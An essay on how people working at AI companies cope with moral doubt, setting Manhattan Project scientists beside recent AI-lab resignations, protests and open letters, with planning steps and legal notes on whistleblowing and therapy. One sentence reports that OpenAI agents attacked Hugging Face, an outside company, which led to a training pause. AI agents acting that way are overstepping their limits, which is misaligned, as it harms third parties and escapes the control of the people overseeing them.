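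Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but his doubts about the work didn't go away. In March 1944, he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up its own attempt, he asked to leave. The authorities suspected him of spying but let him go on condition that he didn't discuss his reasons with colleagues, so he told them he was worried about his wife in Poland.

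In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", Rotblat recalled asking other scientists why they stayed. Most were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. His own departure didn't slow the project down. He had more influence afterwards, through decades of work on disarmament.

Other scientists protested from within. James Franck joined the project's Chicago laboratory in 1942 on the understanding that he could put his views on using the bomb to senior officials. In June 1945, he and six colleagues signed the Franck Report, which argued against a surprise attack on Japan, proposed showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place, and predicted an arms race. Franck took the report to Washington. Five days after the report's date, four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer,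 advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The protest failed, but one signatory, Eugene Rabinowitch, later co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and scientists' lobbying helped put American nuclear research under civilian control in 1946.

It helps to ask whether each of these ways of coping made people feel better by changing the situation or by quieting a justified doubt.

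| In weapons work | Likely equivalent at an AI company | Source of relief |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that the bombs prevent war | "If we stop, someone less careful will build it" | Quieting a doubt, although the belief may be true |
| Keeping work secret from family | Discussing the danger only with colleagues who accept it | Quieting a doubt |
| Successful test explosions | A model that passes its safety tests | Quieting a doubt, unless failure would have stopped the release |
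| Rotblat's departure | Resigning | Changing one's own part |
| The Franck Report | A written objection or an open letter | Trying to change the decision |

A calming belief may be true. Deterrence may well have prevented a war, and an AI company may be more careful than its rivals. But someone who relies on such a belief should be able to name evidence that would make them give it up. For example, if they stay at their company because a rival is reckless, they should know what they would do if the rival agreed to slow down and their own company didn't.

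### The case for staying

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is the fullest recent argument for working at an AI company. In it, Carlsmith explains why he took a job helping to write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He thinks that AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for preventing this, and that a wiser world would not yet let any company build superintelligence.

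He joined because companies can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as studying the most capable models, publishing evidence of frightening behaviour and setting standards for the industry. He also thinks a particular job can be good even if the employer isn't good for the world. By default, a new employee adds to whatever the company is already doing, but someone working on safety may push it in a better direction. If that person left, the company might hire someone who cares less about safety, or hire no one.

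Carlsmith himself points out a weakness in this argument. He distrusts any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when it would be very costly to the business, and those may be the occasions that matter most. He also worries about concentrating safety researchers in one company, and that a salary, equity and like-minded colleagues may affect his judgement. One reader replied that the post reads like a complete case against taking the job. That seems too harsh, since listing objections to a choice doesn't make it wrong. But Carlsmith wrote the post before his first day, when it was easier to be frank about his employer.

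After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who worked there, agreed publicly that the company has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

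These three clearly have not coped by denying the danger. Their statements also show that some senior staff could discuss it publicly, though a new employee on a work visa might feel less safe doing so. But admitting a danger can also become a way of living with it, so someone who stays to make the company safer should be able to name a decision they changed.

### The case for leaving

People who leave stop contributing to work they think is wrong, and can speak more freely about it. A resignation can also be persuasive because the person gives something up. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He left because he expected that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners, although he hadn't seen Anthropic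 compromise on safety to beat competitors.

This argument depends heavily on the person's role at the company. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. When he left, the company lost someone who made its models more capable. A safety researcher who leaves might have made the models safer by staying, unless their work mainly helps the company release models sooner.

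Nobody can count on being heard, either. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while a similar warning from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about one million in its first two days. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because public anger about data centres had grown in between, and warns that spreading widely doesn't make a claim more credible. Attention can also be unwelcome. Sharma writes in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say an honest goodbye before a quiet period, and didn't expect the invitations from podcasts and news programmes.

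Sometimes a job changes into one the person didn't sign up for. David Robinson, who left OpenAI after three and a half years, had joined expecting to build tools to help people with their calendars and work. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he argues that releasing models and learning from the results was fine for chatbots, but systems able to act in the world need backups like those at an airport or a nuclear power station. Like Rotblat, he found his original reason for joining no longer applied.

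Alex Turner makes the strongest argument against staying for the sake of influence. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes drafting 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures that would have kept Google's AI out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He sent them to the head of Google DeepMind, who passed them to policy staff, but the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later he learned from a group chat that Google had signed. He left in June 2026 without another job. He asks when ethically minded insiders would ever win a binding condition if they couldn't win one in so clear a case.

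One defeat is weaker evidence than he suggests. Suppose that insiders with real influence would win some concession in 60% of such disputes, and insiders without it in 10%. Someone who thought both possibilities equally likely should, after one dispute without a concession, put the chance of real influence at

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) = 31%.

After four such disputes in a row, the chance falls to 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.9⁴), or about 4%. The percentages are invented, and the calculation holds only if the disputes are similar and independent. But the example shows why it's worth keeping a record of disagreements instead of judging by the most painful one.

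No study has followed people who left AI companies to find out whether they felt better. Turner writes that after the deal he couldn't do any more work, so staying may not have been a real option for him. Someone in that state needs to leave, take time off or get help, even if they have calculated that they should stay.

### The case for protesting from within

A protest can change a decision without the company losing its most concerned staff. Employees know which objection a manager can't answer and which deadline could move. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage with AI. Several resigned, and Google gave up the project, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. This protest relieved people by changing the situation, judged by the test used for the weapons scientists.

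In 2018 Google adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that ban in February 2025. It signed the classified deal in 2026, although directors and vice presidents were among those who had openly opposed it. One research engineer said the company responded to such concerns by encouraging staff to trust its leaders. Employees who win a promise should therefore ask who can change it and whether the company would have to tell them about a change.

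The largest recent statement by AI company employees was "Pacing the Frontier". On July 28, 2026, 1,134 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They didn't ask any company to stop work. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026), so the letter was hardly a protest against employers. OpenAI itself supported the idea in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

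That support makes the letter more likely to have an effect, because a government can't easily dismiss a request from the whole industry. It also means employees risk little by signing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training that month, but the company's chief executive attributed the pause to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who felt relieved after signing could ask what they will do if the letter has no effect. If they have no answer, signing may have done more to ease their doubts than to address the danger.

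For most people, raising an objection inside the company is the best first step, because they can still leave if it fails. They should make a specific proposal to someone who can change the decision, and set a date for a reply because they could otherwise wait for years.

### Planning before there is a crisis

People make this decision badly when they are frightened, angry or about to receive a large payment, so the following steps are best taken soon after starting the job. Nobody has tested them in a trial.

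1. Write one page on why you took the job and what would make you leave. Choose conditions you could recognise, such as "The company releases a model after the testing team has said in writing that its tests aren't finished" or "A manager tells me to leave a serious result out of a report". Add a condition for slow disappointment: "After 12 months, I can't name a decision that our team changed." For each one, note whether you would first object or ask for a transfer, and how many weeks you would allow.
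2. Review the page every three months with someone who doesn't work at the company or own its shares. To protect confidential information, tell them only which conditions have been met and whether you have reworded any. If you have loosened the same condition twice, they should ask why.
3. Save enough to go. Someone who spends $6,000 a month and would pay another $700 for health insurance needs 6 × $6,700 = $40,200 for six months. Count unvested equity as worth nothing, and avoid a review just before a vesting date, when waiting always looks sensible. Carlsmith planned to keep his living costs low enough that he could leave comfortably even if his shares lost value.
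4. Agree early on what you may say in public. Before starting, he arranged to get approval for writing about his own work at Anthropic but to write freely about AI otherwise, as long as he made clear that he wasn't speaking for the company. He would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave.
5. Find out what leaving would do to your immigration status. Many foreign professionals in the US have at most 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor or change their status, so they need to see an immigration lawyer before they resign.

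The page shouldn't force anyone to resign. Perhaps a manager had a good reason for the release the employee didn't know about. The employee should get the explanation, discuss it with the outside reviewer and wait a couple of weeks, unless the company wants them to do something illegal or dangerous in the meantime. If they stay after a condition has been met, they should write down why, so they can check the reason at the next review.

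Managers can reduce moral distress too. A team lead can let testers record their disagreement in the release documents and have whoever overrules them respond in writing. The lead can also let people leave a project they object to without harming their careers. Testers will still be overruled sometimes, but they will know that someone considered their objections.

### What the law protects

Confidentiality agreements don't prevent all reporting, but legal protection depends on who reports what, and to whom. In June 2024, current and former AI company employees published a letter pointing out that whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", but many of AI's dangers weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to stop silencing criticism about risk, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism and not retaliate, as Time reported.

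California has since closed part of that gap. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The law may not cover an engineer who works on pretraining, as Coxon did, because that isn't risk management. It also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

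A 2016 US federal law lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law. British law protects workers who report a danger if they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be at risk and that reporting it is in the public interest. An employer can't use a confidentiality agreement to override that protection, but disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions. EU rules against retaliation were due to cover reports of AI Act breaches from August 2026.

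All of these rules have exceptions, so anyone thinking of reporting should see an employment lawyer first, preferably one the employer doesn't pay. They shouldn't copy confidential files to a personal device in preparation, because that could break the law or their contract even if the complaint is justified.

People should also read exit documents before signing. In 2024, Vox revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, a practice OpenAI then dropped. Anthropic also used to have secret agreements of this kind. Carlsmith criticises them, though he says the company has discontinued them and no longer enforces the old ones. An employee can ask for time and a lawyer before accepting any payment that requires a promise of silence.

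### What a therapist may hear

Some people in AI safety believe that a confidentiality agreement stops them from discussing their work with an outside therapist. This claim has circulated on a forum without any contract or company rule to support it, so it is no reason to assume that therapy is forbidden. An agreement may still limit what a client can share, because a therapist's duty to keep secrets doesn't release the client from a promise to an employer. American courts often can't force a therapist to reveal what a client said, but that doesn't give the client permission to share trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 has an exception for lawyers and officials that doesn't mention therapists.

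Most of what a client needs to say in therapy isn't secret. They can describe their sleep, guilt, fear and drinking, and say "I objected to a decision, I was overruled, and I think someone could get hurt." They can leave out the model's name, test results, code, security weaknesses and unreleased plans. If the therapist needs more, the client can describe a similar case from the news.

Employees can resolve any remaining doubt about what they may tell a clinician by asking a lawyer, before they need help, whether their agreement has an exception for health care. Employers can remove that doubt by adding a sentence to the agreement that lets staff talk to a licensed clinician about how their work affects them, and by listing the technical details that remain off limits. People who handle classified government information face stricter rules and should ask their security office for a clinician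 with clearance. Someone who is thinking of suicide shouldn't wait for any of this, because they can tell a doctor or a crisis line how they feel without revealing anything about a model.
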